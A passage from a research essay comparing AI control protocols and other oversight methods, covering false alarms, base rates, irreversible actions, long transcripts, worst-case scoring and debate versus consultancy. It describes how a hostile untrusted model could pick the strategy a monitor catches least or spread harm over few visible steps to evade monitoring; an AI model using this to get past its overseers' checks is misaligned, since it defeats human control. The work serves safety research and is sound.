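The 95% figure is invented, and it probably would not stay constant through a session. The untrusted model, when honest, may notice a clumsy replacement and repair it, which is one reason for optimism. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, argues that success on a long task depends more on noticing and recovering from failures than on the quality of each step. But a model's earlier errors can also make later ones more likely, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) studies as "self-conditioning". A manual review attributed roughly 20% of failures on one set of agent tasks, 33% on another and 48% on a third to something similar, though judging which steps were correct was partly subjective. *LEAD* (2026) reports that accuracy drops quickly over long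 sequences of dependent steps even when each step is simple, so a trusted model's good record on isolated steps is weak evidence that it will do well in a long session. Testers could measure how much replacements hurt by replacing random steps in honest sessions and counting how many tasks still succeed.

### When harm is rare

Harmful sessions may also be very rare, which affects how much an alarm means. Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful, and a protocol catches 90% of harmful sessions while raising false alarms on 2% of honest ones. These are rates for whole sessions. Among 10,000 sessions, a reviewer can expect 0.9 real alarms and about 200 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 220 is real. In general, if *p* is the share of sessions that are harmful, the share of alarms that are real is

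*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *c* and *f* are now the catch and false-alarm rates for a session. People tend to ignore *p* when they interpret an alarm, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson (1999) brought this argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson imagined a small office network that logs a million records a day and suffers two break-ins, each touching about ten records. If a detector caught every intrusive record and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusive records, that share would drop to 58%. But if its false-alarm rate rose to one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to them. In a journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty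 of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson calls the false-alarm rate the limiting factor. The number of break-ins is an assumption, as is the one session in 10,000 used here.

A test can easily make a monitor look too reliable if a large share of its runs are harmful. The best monitor in *StepShield* was a language model that caught 95.4% of harmful runs and raised false alarms on 5.6% of harmless ones. Felicia and colleagues calculate that about 60% of its alarms would be real if 8.1% of runs were harmful, as in their larger test set. If one run in 10,000 were harmful, about one alarm in 590 would be real at the same rates.

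The rarity of harmful sessions can change which protocol a developer should prefer, even though it doesn't change any monitor's catch rate or false-alarm rate, because it can make even a low false-alarm rate intolerable. If one session in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions, half its alarms will be real only if it raises false alarms in about 0.009% of sessions. With 50 actions per session, that is fewer than two false alarms per million actions, which is too low a rate for a coding test of a few hundred tasks to measure. This limit matters most when a person has to investigate every flag. A protocol that resamples or uses the trusted model's step can tolerate many more false alarms, because each one only uses some computing time or results in a weaker step.

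*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time" policies, which give security teams a middle way between investigating every alarm and ignoring them all. Waiting is reasonable when the suspect is a user account that someone can investigate next week, but much riskier when an agent's next command could delete a database.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, point out that a filter can stop a harmful sentence after a model writes it, but nothing can take back an email an agent has sent or a payment it has made. A careful review that would finish in time on a coding task may therefore finish too late to prevent damage in a shell session.

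Irreversible actions also remove some of the extra chances a long session gives to catch an attack. If the third of five visible steps does the damage, only the first three offer a chance to catch the attack in time. A's catch rate then falls from 41% to 27%, and B's from 92% to 78%. B still leads, but if a single action does the damage, the catch rates fall to the single-step rates of 10% for A and 40% for B.

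Felicia and colleagues measured timing separately from catch rate. On 108 harmful runs, they counted an alarm as timely if it came at the first harmful step or within three steps after it. A monitor based on 847 text patterns caught 86% of the runs, while a hybrid that passed uncertain cases to a language model caught 76%. But the hybrid gave timely alarms on more of them, about 30% of all harmful runs compared with about 20% for the pattern-based monitor. Most of the pattern-based monitor's catches were false alarms on earlier, harmless code in runs that later turned harmful. It also flagged 78% of harmless runs, compared with 44% for the hybrid. The language model on its own ranked first on both measures, with timely alarms on about 85% of harmful runs.

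An alarm that comes three steps late may not prevent the harm, so it is safest to judge each action before it runs. The monitors in *StepShield* worked this way, and *ScopeJudge* (2026) studies the same arrangement for agents that test computer security. The agent has to wait for a verdict at every step. A person can hardly approve thousands of commands a day, which favours protocols that can respond to a flag automatically.

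### Longer records

The monitor also has more to read in a long session. *ScopeJudge* compares several choices of what to show a judge. The shortest input is only the rules and the proposed action, and the longest is the full transcript so far. If each of 50 actions adds 1,000 tokens and the monitor rereads everything before each one, it reads about 1.3 million tokens, compared with 50,000 for a single reading at the end.

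A monitor that reads less of a session costs less to run but can miss some kinds of harm. In Mohammadi's experiment, set in a simulated customer-support desk, a judge saw only the user's request and the agent's final reply. None of the four types of planted fault changed that reply, so the judge flagged faulty runs exactly as often as the clean runs they came from. Its apparent catch rates of 34% to 76% therefore didn't show that it could detect the faults. When the same model checked every step, it caught all of them. A monitor that needs only the final product on coding tasks may need different input in a session.

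Reading more has its own problems. *The Horizon Gap* notes that models use information less reliably when it is near the middle of a long input. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested three ways for AI judges to search a log for the step that caused an agent to fail. Searching step by step was the most accurate of the three, but it also lost the most accuracy as logs grew. Its lead disappeared on the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, where all three methods were close to 0% accuracy.

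Newer models can handle longer logs. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 on a similar task and found no comparable decline on the dataset from the 2025 study, although it also used a different search method. The decline reappeared on three benchmarks with much larger logs, some several megabytes long. The paper's repeated search generally beat a single reading, but on two of the three benchmarks this advantage disappeared for the longest third of logs. Naming the exact step that caused a failure is harder than flagging a suspicious session, so these results probably overstate the difficulty for a monitor.

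Evidence is mixed on whether judges in general do worse on longer text. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) reports that judges did worse as the number of characters increased. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports a general decline with length on three of six datasets, fairly consistent across models, but concludes that the effect depends on the dataset.

Because trusted models are weaker, it matters how well small models handle long inputs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers to inputs of roughly 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. A small model built for such decisions was right 62.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The larger general models ranged from about 71% for Claude Haiku to 82% for GPT-5.6. The test does not show how much of the gap came from length. Two other models could accept only 32,000 tokens, so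 they rejected most of the longest items.

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) comes closest to measuring how session length affects a ranking of monitors. Seven language models compared two runs of the same request under an explicit rule to decide whether a service had leaked one customer's data to another. As sessions lengthened from 2 turns to 64, average accuracy declined smoothly, but no individual model followed the average. Five were stable or improved by up to 9 points, while two lost as much as 39 points and ended barely above chance. Those two had been nearly perfect on short sessions, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop. The sessions were synthetic and the models are now old, so which models held up matters less than the short test's failure to tell them apart.

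A long session can also change how the untrusted model behaves. Li and colleagues cite evidence that models' refusal rates shift by 30% to 70% once the input passes 100,000 tokens. They also describe agents that lost instructions such as "confirm before acting" when software summarised a long record to save space. A protocol could therefore have to handle a different mix of honest mistakes in long sessions, and a monitor that works from summaries could miss the instruction that made an action wrong.

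### Expected effects on the four families

The table below applies these effects to the four families of protocol. It is reasoning, not measurement.

| Effect of longer sessions | Should favour | Should count against |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms add up | Resampling, defer-to-trusted | Trusted or untrusted monitoring, if a flag blocks the session |
| Replaced steps add up | Resampling | Defer-to-trusted |
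| Harm is rare | Resampling, defer-to-trusted | Trusted or untrusted monitoring, if a person reviews each flag |
| Actions are irreversible | Resampling, defer-to-trusted | Trusted or untrusted monitoring, if review comes afterwards |
| Records are long | Untrusted monitoring | Trusted monitoring, defer-to-trusted |

The case against blocking is the strongest because it follows from arithmetic, unless false alarms are heavily clustered. Resampling does well in four rows, but all four assume that a second answer usually clears a false alarm. If it doesn't, resampling blocks nearly as much honest work as trusted monitoring does and stops less harm. Defer-to-trusted should do best when sessions are long enough that blocking would stop too much honest work, but short enough to need only a few replacements. The trusted model must also be able to take over a half-finished job.

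The advantage for untrusted monitoring is the least certain. A stronger model should follow a long record better, but a copy of the untrusted model may overlook the same things at every step, which would make its misses highly correlated. The monitor would then gain little from seeing five harmful steps instead of one. A hostile model could also choose to do its harm in as few visible steps as possible, so the setting alone doesn't determine how many there are.

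## How far does the order depend on the opponent used in the test?

A hostile model can choose its strategy for attempting harm, but a safety score covers only the attempts that the testers' opponent made. A method usually catches some strategies more often than others, so testers have to combine these catch rates into a single score to rank methods.

### Average case and worst case

An average-case score weights the catch rate against each strategy, *c*(*i*), by how often the testers expect to meet that strategy, *w*(*i*). A worst-case score is the lowest catch rate:

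average case = Σ *w*(*i*)*c*(*i*)

worst case = min *c*(*i*).

Research on image classifiers, models that assign a label to a picture, uses both averages and worst cases. In *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of the same name, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) score classifiers on two kinds of altered picture. For damage of the kind that occurs naturally, they average accuracy over types and severities, because nobody is choosing the damage to cause a mistake. For adversarial examples, which someone has altered slightly so that the classifier will mislabel them, they count the worst case. They also repeat a criticism of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, for averaging over attacks.

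Natural damage doesn't depend on which classifier is in use, so past frequencies are a fair guide to how much weight each kind of damage should get in an average. A hostile model that discovers a weak point can use the same strategy every time, which puts all the weight on the lowest catch rate. A developer who claims that a protocol stops at least 70% of attacks, whatever the untrusted model tries, is therefore making a claim about the worst case. An average supports only a claim about a model that uses the strategies in the assumed proportions. A hostile model may not know which strategy is best, and would then do less well than the worst case suggests, but the developer has no good way to find out how much it knows.

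### When the setting adds a strategy

In this invented example, two strategies are available in a simple setting and a richer setting allows a third.

| | Method A catches | Method B catches |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 90% | 75% |
| Strategy 2 | 80% | 75% |
| Strategy 3, richer setting only | 40% | 70% |
| Average of the first two | 85% | 75% |
| Lowest of the first two | 80% | 75% |
| Average of all three | 70% | 73% |
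| Lowest of all three | 40% | 70% |

On both measures, A ranks first in the simple setting and B ranks first in the richer one. Neither method got worse at anything it did before. Crossing detection curves did not cause this reversal, though they caused the one in the discussion of long sessions.

A larger attack surface gives an attacker more strategies. If a method's catch rates against the old strategies stay the same, adding new ones can lower its worst-case catch rate or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. Its average can move either way. The worst case may fall more for one method than for another. One new strategy reverses the worst-case order of two methods only if the old leader's catch rate against it is below both the other method's old worst case and the other method's catch rate against the new strategy. In the example, A's 40% is below both B's old 75% and its new 70%. A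 shell session generally offers more strategies than a coding task, so a method that does very well against most strategies and badly against a few is more likely to lose its place there than a method with no serious gaps. This reasoning doesn't apply if the new setting also changes the old catch rates, as it can when harm takes several visible steps.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case much like this example. It tested 20 classifiers with built-in defences on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, under four limits on what an attacker may change. Each score compares a classifier, over all sizes of change, with an ideal that uses the strongest of the 20 for each picture. The table gives the scores of two classifiers, one by Gowal and colleagues and one by Rade and colleagues.

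| What the limit applies to | Gowal | Rade |
|---|---|---|
| The largest change to any pixel | 87.7 | 54.5 |
| The overall distance from the original | 54.2 | 82.0 |
| The sum of all changes | 25.5 | 64.1 |
| The number of pixels changed | 36.0 | 50.1 |

Under the first limit, Gowal's classifier ranks first of the 20 and Rade's 12th. Across all four limits, Rade's has the higher average (63 against 51) and the higher minimum (50.1 against 25.5). These combined figures are rough because each row has its own ideal, but the reversal is large. Gowal's team trained its classifier against the first kind of change and Rade's team against the second, and each classifier did best on the kind it was trained against. But a wider attack surface does not always reorder the methods. Among ten classifiers for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, one ranked first under three of the limits and third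 under the other.

The order also depends on how much the attacker may change the input. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 comparison of defences, observed that which of two models is more robust can depend on the size of the change or the number of steps the attacker takes. When Scionis and colleagues varied the permitted size of the change on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five ranks. The leaderboard in *MultiRobustBench* (2023) uses 180 combinations of nine attack types and 20 strengths, but it can't cover every attack because, as the paper notes, the space of possible attacks is infinite.

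### Unequal effort

A worst-case score also depends on how hard the testers looked for the worst case. Suppose that a method's catch rates across all possible strategies spread evenly from 50% to 100%, and that testers try *k* of them at random. The lowest rate they find will average

50 + 50/(*k* + 1)

per cent. With two tries, this is 67%, and with ten it is 55%. Two equally good methods would therefore look 12 points apart if testers tried two strategies on one and ten on the other. The method that faced ten would rank lower five times out of six, because the worst of the 12 results is five times as likely to be among its ten as among the other's two.

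More testing shrinks the gap in scores but does not remove the bias in the ranking. If one protocol faces 20 tries and another faces 100, the expected gap is only about two points, but the second would still rank lower five times out of six. If coding testers worked hardest against one protocol and shell testers against another, that alone could reverse the order between the two settings.

Noise pushes worst-case scores down too. Suppose a method catches exactly 80% of attempts whatever the strategy, and testers run 90 attempts with each of ten strategies. Some results will be lower than others by chance, and the lowest will average about 73%. With only two strategies, still at 90 attempts each, the lowest would average about 78%. As with regret, fresh trials remove this bias if testers run them on the strategy that looked worst.

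Apart from noise, more searching for attacks can only make a method look weaker. Croce and colleagues therefore treat every score from an attack as an upper bound on a classifier's true robustness. This means testers can sometimes reject a classifier early. Scionis and colleagues ran a third of their full test on one classifier, and it already scored below another classifier's full-test score at every size of input change. The rest of the test could only have widened the gap, so they could reject the first classifier. If it had scored higher, they would have had to continue. The rejection holds only for that set of attacks, since a new attack might break the higher-scoring classifier.

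### A re-test of published defences

By 2020, researchers had published many defences for image classifiers, and most had tested their own defence with attacks they chose and tuned themselves. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested more than 50 defended classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no adjustment for each defence. They measured robust accuracy, the share of pictures a classifier still labels correctly under attack.

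The usual attack at the time altered a picture step by step, using a signal from the classifier about which changes would most increase its error. Some defences weakened that signal without removing the vulnerability, so the attack failed and the defence looked strong. Croce and Hein made the search less dependent on the size of the signal and added an attack that does not use it. One classifier labelled 89% of pictures correctly under the first of the four attacks and none under the second.

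Croce and Hein tested 49 classifiers whose output involved no randomness, and all but one scored lower than their creators had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them and 30 points for eight. All nine randomised classifiers they tested also scored lower, seven of them by more than 10 points. On average, their tests used about as much computing power as the original ones, so much of the difference came from how effective and varied the attacks were. Counting attempts or computer hours is therefore not enough to show that two methods faced equal effort.

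The order changed considerably among the 25 classifiers tested on CIFAR-10 with the same limit on changes to the images, the largest comparable group in the results. Kendall's tau between their reported and re-tested scores is 0.36, so about a third of all pairs swapped. Four of the five classifiers with the highest reported scores fell to 16th, 17th, 21st and 22nd place. A developer who chose the reported leader would have got a robust accuracy of 36.5%, compared with 59.5% for the best classifier in the group. This regret of 23 points is slightly worse than the 21 points expected from choosing at random. A shortlist of the top three would have avoided this regret, because the best classifier had the third-highest reported score.

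Most of the change in the order came from nine classifiers that lost between 11 and 40 points. The other 16 lost less than six points each, and tau among them is 0.85. The published order of these 25 classifiers was a good guide except where the original test had failed badly, but nobody could tell from the published scores which tests had failed.

Only one classifier's score did not fall in the re-test. Its creators had already tested it unusually thoroughly, restarting their attack 180 times. It ranked 13th of the 25 on reported scores but fifth in the re-test, because the careful original testing had made it look worse than eight classifiers that were in fact weaker.

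Averaging over the four attacks would have hidden part of the problem, because the reported leader, by Zhang and Xu, still comes first on average, with 54% against 47% for an older defence by Madry and colleagues. In the worst case, the older defence leads by 44% to 36.5%. AutoAttack measures the worst case picture by picture, so a classifier fails on a picture if any of the four attacks succeeds. This is stricter than taking the lowest of the four separate scores, which would give Zhang and Xu's classifier 37.5%. The equivalent for a control protocol would be an opponent that knew the best strategy for each task. Testers should state which version of the worst case they use, because the two can rank methods differently.

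### What happened to the leaderboards

AutoAttack became the standard test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that the main benchmark still uses it. A shared test removes much of the difference in effort, but no fixed set of attacks is equally strong against every defence. In an early example from the *RobustBench* paper, AutoAttack lowered a classifier's robust accuracy from the reported 52.4% to 18.5%, and running one of the four attacks 30 times instead of once lowered it to 7.4%. Croce and colleagues then added an automatic warning for similar cases, and encourage other researchers to submit attacks designed for particular defences.

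RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which lists 99 classifiers, gives both the AutoAttack score and the lowest score from any known attack. The two orders are nearly identical, with about 16 of 4,851 pairs ranked differently, for a tau of 0.99. But the leader under AutoAttack drops from 75.3% to 73.1% under an attack adapted to it and loses first place to a classifier at 73.7%. Choosing it would mean a regret of only 0.6 points. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more categories, the leader lost first place in the same way, dropping from 44.8% to 42.3%, behind a rival at 42.7%.

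The errors are concentrated near the top of the ranking, where they matter most for choosing a method. Three of the five highest AutoAttack scores on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard fell by more than two points under other attacks, and one of those classifiers dropped from fifth to 16th. Only one of the other 94 scores fell by more than two points. Researchers may attack the leaders harder, but ranking by score would also produce this pattern, because classifiers with inflated scores tend to rise to the top. A control protocol that ranks first against one fixed opponent would likewise tend to have an inflated score.

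Papers still differ in how much effort they put into the attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a robust accuracy of 51.3% for its own training method under a common single attack and 42.4% under AutoAttack, a difference larger than many gaps between competing methods. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a lighter version of AutoAttack that omits one attack, uses 40 steps instead of 100 and tests a quarter of the images. This version gives scores about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. The paper tests competing methods the same way, so its own comparisons are fair in this respect, but comparing its scores with the leaderboard's would slightly favour the new method.

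Croce and colleagues got a fairly stable ranking partly by excluding randomised classifiers and two other kinds of defence for which they had no reliable standard test. A standard opponent for control protocols would have a similar problem, because resampling relies on fresh random answers while simple trusted monitoring judges one answer. An opponent designed for trusted monitoring could be a weak test of resampling. Leaving resampling out would make the ranking more reliable but less useful to a developer who is considering resampling.

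### Opponents that no current model resembles

One objection to worst-case tests is that they rank methods against an opponent nobody will meet. Human testers can study a protocol for weeks and try again after each failure, and the strategy they report may require more planning ability or more knowledge of the protocol than any current model has. In the invented example, a developer who prepares for strategy 3 will choose B. But if no model uses strategy 3 and attacks are split equally between the other two, B lets through 25% of them, while A would have let through 15%.

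*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises a version of this objection. It calls AutoAttack's default setting "unrealistically strong" because the altered pictures are so different from ordinary ones that even simple detectors spot nearly all of them. An attack that beats a classifier in the test would therefore rarely succeed against a classifier with a detector in front of it. But an attacker who knew about the detector would probably choose different alterations. The better remedy is to add the detector to the test and let the opponent attack the whole system. For a control protocol, that system includes human review and any other safeguard that would be used in practice.

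An opponent can also be too strong to give a useful ranking. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many properties of image classifiers, used weaker attacks than AutoAttack because AutoAttack cut the accuracy of nearly all the classifiers without special defences to below 10%. When every method fails against the strongest opponent, that test can't rank them, even if some would do much better than others against a moderately capable one.

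The main reply to the objection is that a developer can test, at least roughly, whether a model is able to carry out a strategy, and may reasonably leave out strategies that are far beyond it. It is much harder to establish how often a hostile model would choose each strategy, because its past behaviour may be part of the deception. Even without deception, tests before deployment can miss what a model does in use, as OpenAI found. To choose A over B for its average-case performance, the developer has to estimate how often each strategy would be used. If strategies 1 and 2 are equally common and strategy 3 makes up a share *w* of attempts, A catches 85 − 45*w* per cent and B catches 75 − 5*w* per cent, so A is better only if *w* is below one quarter. If the developer is wrong about *w*, A could catch up to 30 percentage points fewer attempts than B, while B could catch at most 10 points fewer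 than A.

A protocol may also stay in use after the developer replaces the untrusted model with a more capable one, which may be able to use strategies its predecessor couldn't. Testers never find every strategy, so testing against an opponent with more skill and time than the model has gives some protection against the ones they missed.

The objection is strongest when a developer is choosing a protocol for one known model over a short period and can show that the model fails at the strategy even when it tries. The developer is then justified in removing that strategy from the test, but should still base any safety claim on the worst case among the remaining strategies. If testers publish the catch rate against each strategy, developers can remove the ones that do not apply and rank the protocols again.

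## Do other methods of overseeing AI keep their order from task to task?

Control protocols are part of scalable oversight, a wider field that studies how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Researchers have tested several other oversight methods on many kinds of task within a single study. When a study uses the same models and procedure for every task, a reversal in the methods' ranking is much easier to interpret than one between separate studies.

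### Debate on nine tasks

The early large test came from Google DeepMind. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had a language model act as judge and choose between a right and a wrong answer to each question. They compared three methods:

- In direct answering, the judge chooses without help.
- In consultancy, a stronger model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The testers have it argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.
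- In debate, two copies of the stronger model argue for opposite answers, and the judge reads the exchange before choosing.

The study used nine tasks with 128 questions each and took about 5 million model calls. In three tasks, the answer depended on an article that the judge could not see. The debaters and the consultant could read it and quote passages, and software showed the judge whether each quotation was genuine. In five others, covering mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, everyone had the same information. The ninth used questions with images, which everyone could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant, and four models of differing strength took turns as judge.

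Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. If the two methods were equally good and the tasks independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 512. The paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether debate's lead on the image task was statistically significant. Debate did less well against direct answering. This table shows whether debate or direct answering did better for each judge.

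| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Same information for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Debate no better | Direct answering |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate | Debate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | Debate | Direct answering |

The one win for debate in the right-hand column is weak evidence, because its p-value of 0.037 would not pass the usual correction for testing four judges. On the image task, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly. When the testers let the judge read the article, direct answering beat debate with every judge, so debate had recovered only part of what the judge lost by not seeing it.

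### Why one order held and the other did not

Consultancy's design puts the judge at a disadvantage, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge that always believes the consultant is therefore right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger, more persuasive consultants and became less accurate as a result. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that human judges also had trouble, and that many of their errors came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence.

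Debate probably kept its lead over consultancy from reading comprehension to mathematics because the judge in a debate always gets an argument for the right answer, whatever the subject. Kenton and colleagues therefore describe consultancy as a weak baseline and treat the result as encouraging but limited.

Direct answering has no such handicap, and its score depends on how much the judge already knows. A judge that cannot see the article is often close to guessing, so a few genuine quotations help a lot. If the judge can see everything, a debate helps only if the judge can use the arguments to correct its own mistakes. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on a logic task in which their strongest judge had chosen wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's case. *Debate Helps Weak Judges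 Reward Stronger Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes debates that reveal hidden evidence from debates about code or puzzles that the judge can see in full, where the question is whether criticism helps the judge check an answer.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that training also played a part, because developers train and select models to answer questions directly but rarely to judge debates. If so, a little training in judging could raise debate's rank on the same tasks.

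Cutting the exchange from three rounds to one, letting one debater reply to the other within a round, and giving the judge worked examples had no significant effect on accuracy. The ranking of the methods depended much more on what the judge knew and how capable it was than on how the testers arranged the conversation. For control protocols, this suggests comparing what the monitor can see in the old and new settings before considering the details of its instructions. A protocol that does well because it gives the monitor information it would otherwise lack may lose its advantage in a setting where the monitor already has that information.

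### When the consultant chooses its side

Even the order that held on all nine tasks depended on assigning models the answers they argued for. Kenton and colleagues also analysed "open" versions of consultancy and debate, in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, argues for the answer it would have chosen itself. To do this, they kept only the existing conversations in which the assigned answer matched the model's own choice. The model's own choice was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images.

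When the article was hidden, judges were now more accurate under consultancy than under debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both methods, while weaker judges did better with consultancy. Debate was no longer ahead, even though the questions, models and transcripts came from the same experiment.

This is because judges tended to follow the consultant whether it was right or wrong. Debate made them slightly less accurate when the stronger model had chosen correctly, but much more accurate when it had chosen incorrectly. These invented figures show the effect on average accuracy.

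| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the stronger model is right | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy when the stronger model is wrong | 20% | 50% |
| Average if it is right half the time | 55% | 65% |
| Average if it is right 88% of the time | 82% | 76% |

With these figures, consultancy is better once the stronger model is right more than 75% of the time. In practice the judge's accuracy in each row would also shift, because the questions a model gets wrong by itself tend to be harder than average. Still, choosing between the two averages is much like choosing how to weight an opponent's strategies. A developer who thinks the model is usually honest might reasonably prefer consultancy, while one worried about a hostile model should look at the second row, where debate has a large lead.

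### Human judges and a fairer baseline

Later experiments with people have supported debate more clearly. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after 448 sessions of each method. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy under consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Both groups had a second chance to think, so extra time alone cannot explain the gain from debate. Among people who began with sceptical views, both methods improved accuracy, and debate's lead of 4.7 points could have been chance.

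*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also reports that debate significantly improved people's accuracy, while consultancy made them more confident but no more accurate. When weaker AI models were the judges, the effect of debate ranged from significant improvements to declines. Debate therefore ranks above unaided judgement for people in both studies, but its rank varies for AI judges, which agrees with the mixed results from Google DeepMind. The trusted model does most of the monitoring in a control protocol, so the results for AI judges are probably more relevant.

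*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate and a cooperative method called disagreement resolution with a baseline called "double consultancy", on questions where two models had given different answers. In double consultancy, the judge reads separate answers and reasoning from both models, which never interact. This avoids a handicap of the usual baseline, which can leave the judge with a single advocate for the wrong answer. The interactive methods generally did better, but on one very hard set of multiple-choice questions, with GPT-4o and Claude as the two models, double consultancy had the highest accuracy, at 56.8–58.0%. The paper suggests that the difficulty of following a conversation of several turns may have outweighed its benefit to the judge.

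This exception depended on the models as well as the task, since it appeared with only one of the two pairs. The models also affected the size of the leads. Disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 4.3% with GPT-4o and Claude, and by 21.3% with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2. The same method won on average with both pairs, but a small lead is much easier to reverse.

### A different measure of success

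These comparisons all rank methods by how often the judge reaches the right answer. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that this is the wrong measure, because a judge can be accurate by trusting a model that happens to be honest. They prefer to measure how much a model gains by telling the truth.

Suppose an agent argues for an answer and the judge then states the probability that this answer is correct. Let *p*(true) be that probability when the agent argues for the true answer, and *p*(false) the probability when it argues for the false one. The agent score difference is

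ASD = ln *p*(true) − ln *p*(false).

If the judge gives a truthful agent's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying agent's answer 0.6, the score is ln(0.8/0.6), or about 0.29. The two probabilities do not have to add up to one, because they come from separate conversations. A positive score means that an agent trying to be believed does better by telling the truth, and a score of zero means that it would do just as well by lying.

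Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate the difference with a deliberately useless method, OpenTrust, in which the agent chooses its answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be over 90% accurate while providing no oversight. OpenTrust's ASD is ln 1 − ln 1 = 0. The next table compares OpenTrust with the judge from the worked example. The first two rows give the average probability each judge assigns to the correct answer.

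| | OpenTrust | Judge in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent truthful 90% of the time | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Agent truthful half the time | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Agent score difference | 0 | 0.29 |

OpenTrust ranks first in the top row and last in the other two. On the measure used in the first two rows, the order changes when the agent is truthful two thirds of the time. Two teams could observe the same behaviour and publish opposite rankings because they chose different measures or assumed different rates of honesty. ASD does not require guessing how often the agent will be honest, which is a considerable advantage if the agent might be hiding its intentions.

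However, a ranking by ASD can depend on how the judge's probabilities are scored. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues explain the measure with logarithms but use squared errors in their experiments, to avoid infinite scores. With squared errors, their formula simplifies to 2 × (*p*(true) − *p*(false)), whereas the logarithmic version depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose that the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.2 and a liar with probability 0.1 under method X, and that the figures are 0.9 and 0.5 under method Y. X ranks first with logarithms (0.69 against 0.59), but Y ranks first with squared errors (0.8 against 0.2). Method X, under which the judge believes almost nothing, resembles a control protocol that is very safe but of little use.

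In a small demonstration, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues applied the squared-error version to 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Some of the agents had a calculator, but the judge did not. Debate ranked first. Consultancy ranked below a judge working alone and below a method in which the judge read one argument and could not ask questions. Talking to the consultant seems to have made the judge easier to mislead.

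Debate therefore led consultancy on the new measure, as it had on the old one. It also beat the unaided judge, although Kenton and colleagues had found little or no such benefit on tasks of this type. The new measure is probably not the main reason for this difference, because for debate and for an unaided judge it amounts to how strongly the judge believes the right answer. The agents, the judge and the calculator had also changed, and we cannot tell from one judge and 100 questions which change mattered. The lying agents were models told to argue for a false answer, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might argue differently.

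### Reading a model's reasoning or only its actions

Work on monitoring comes closer to the choices in a control protocol. Many current models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares monitors that read this reasoning with monitors that see only the model's actions and final answers. It uses 13 evaluations with a total of 24 environments, which fall into three groups:

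- Intervention tests change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can detect that the change influenced the model.
- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions and ask whether the monitor can tell which steps the model took.
- Outcome tests look at something that the testers can check, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and ask whether the monitor can predict it.

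The study's measure is called g-mean². As *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains, it multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor identifies by the share of negative cases that it correctly leaves alone. In terms of a catch rate *c* and a false-alarm rate *f*,

g-mean² = *c*(1 − *f*).

A monitor that catches 80% of harmful cases with false alarms on 10% of harmless ones scores 0.72. Flagging everything catches every harmful case, and flagging nothing raises no false alarms, but both score zero. Flagging half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

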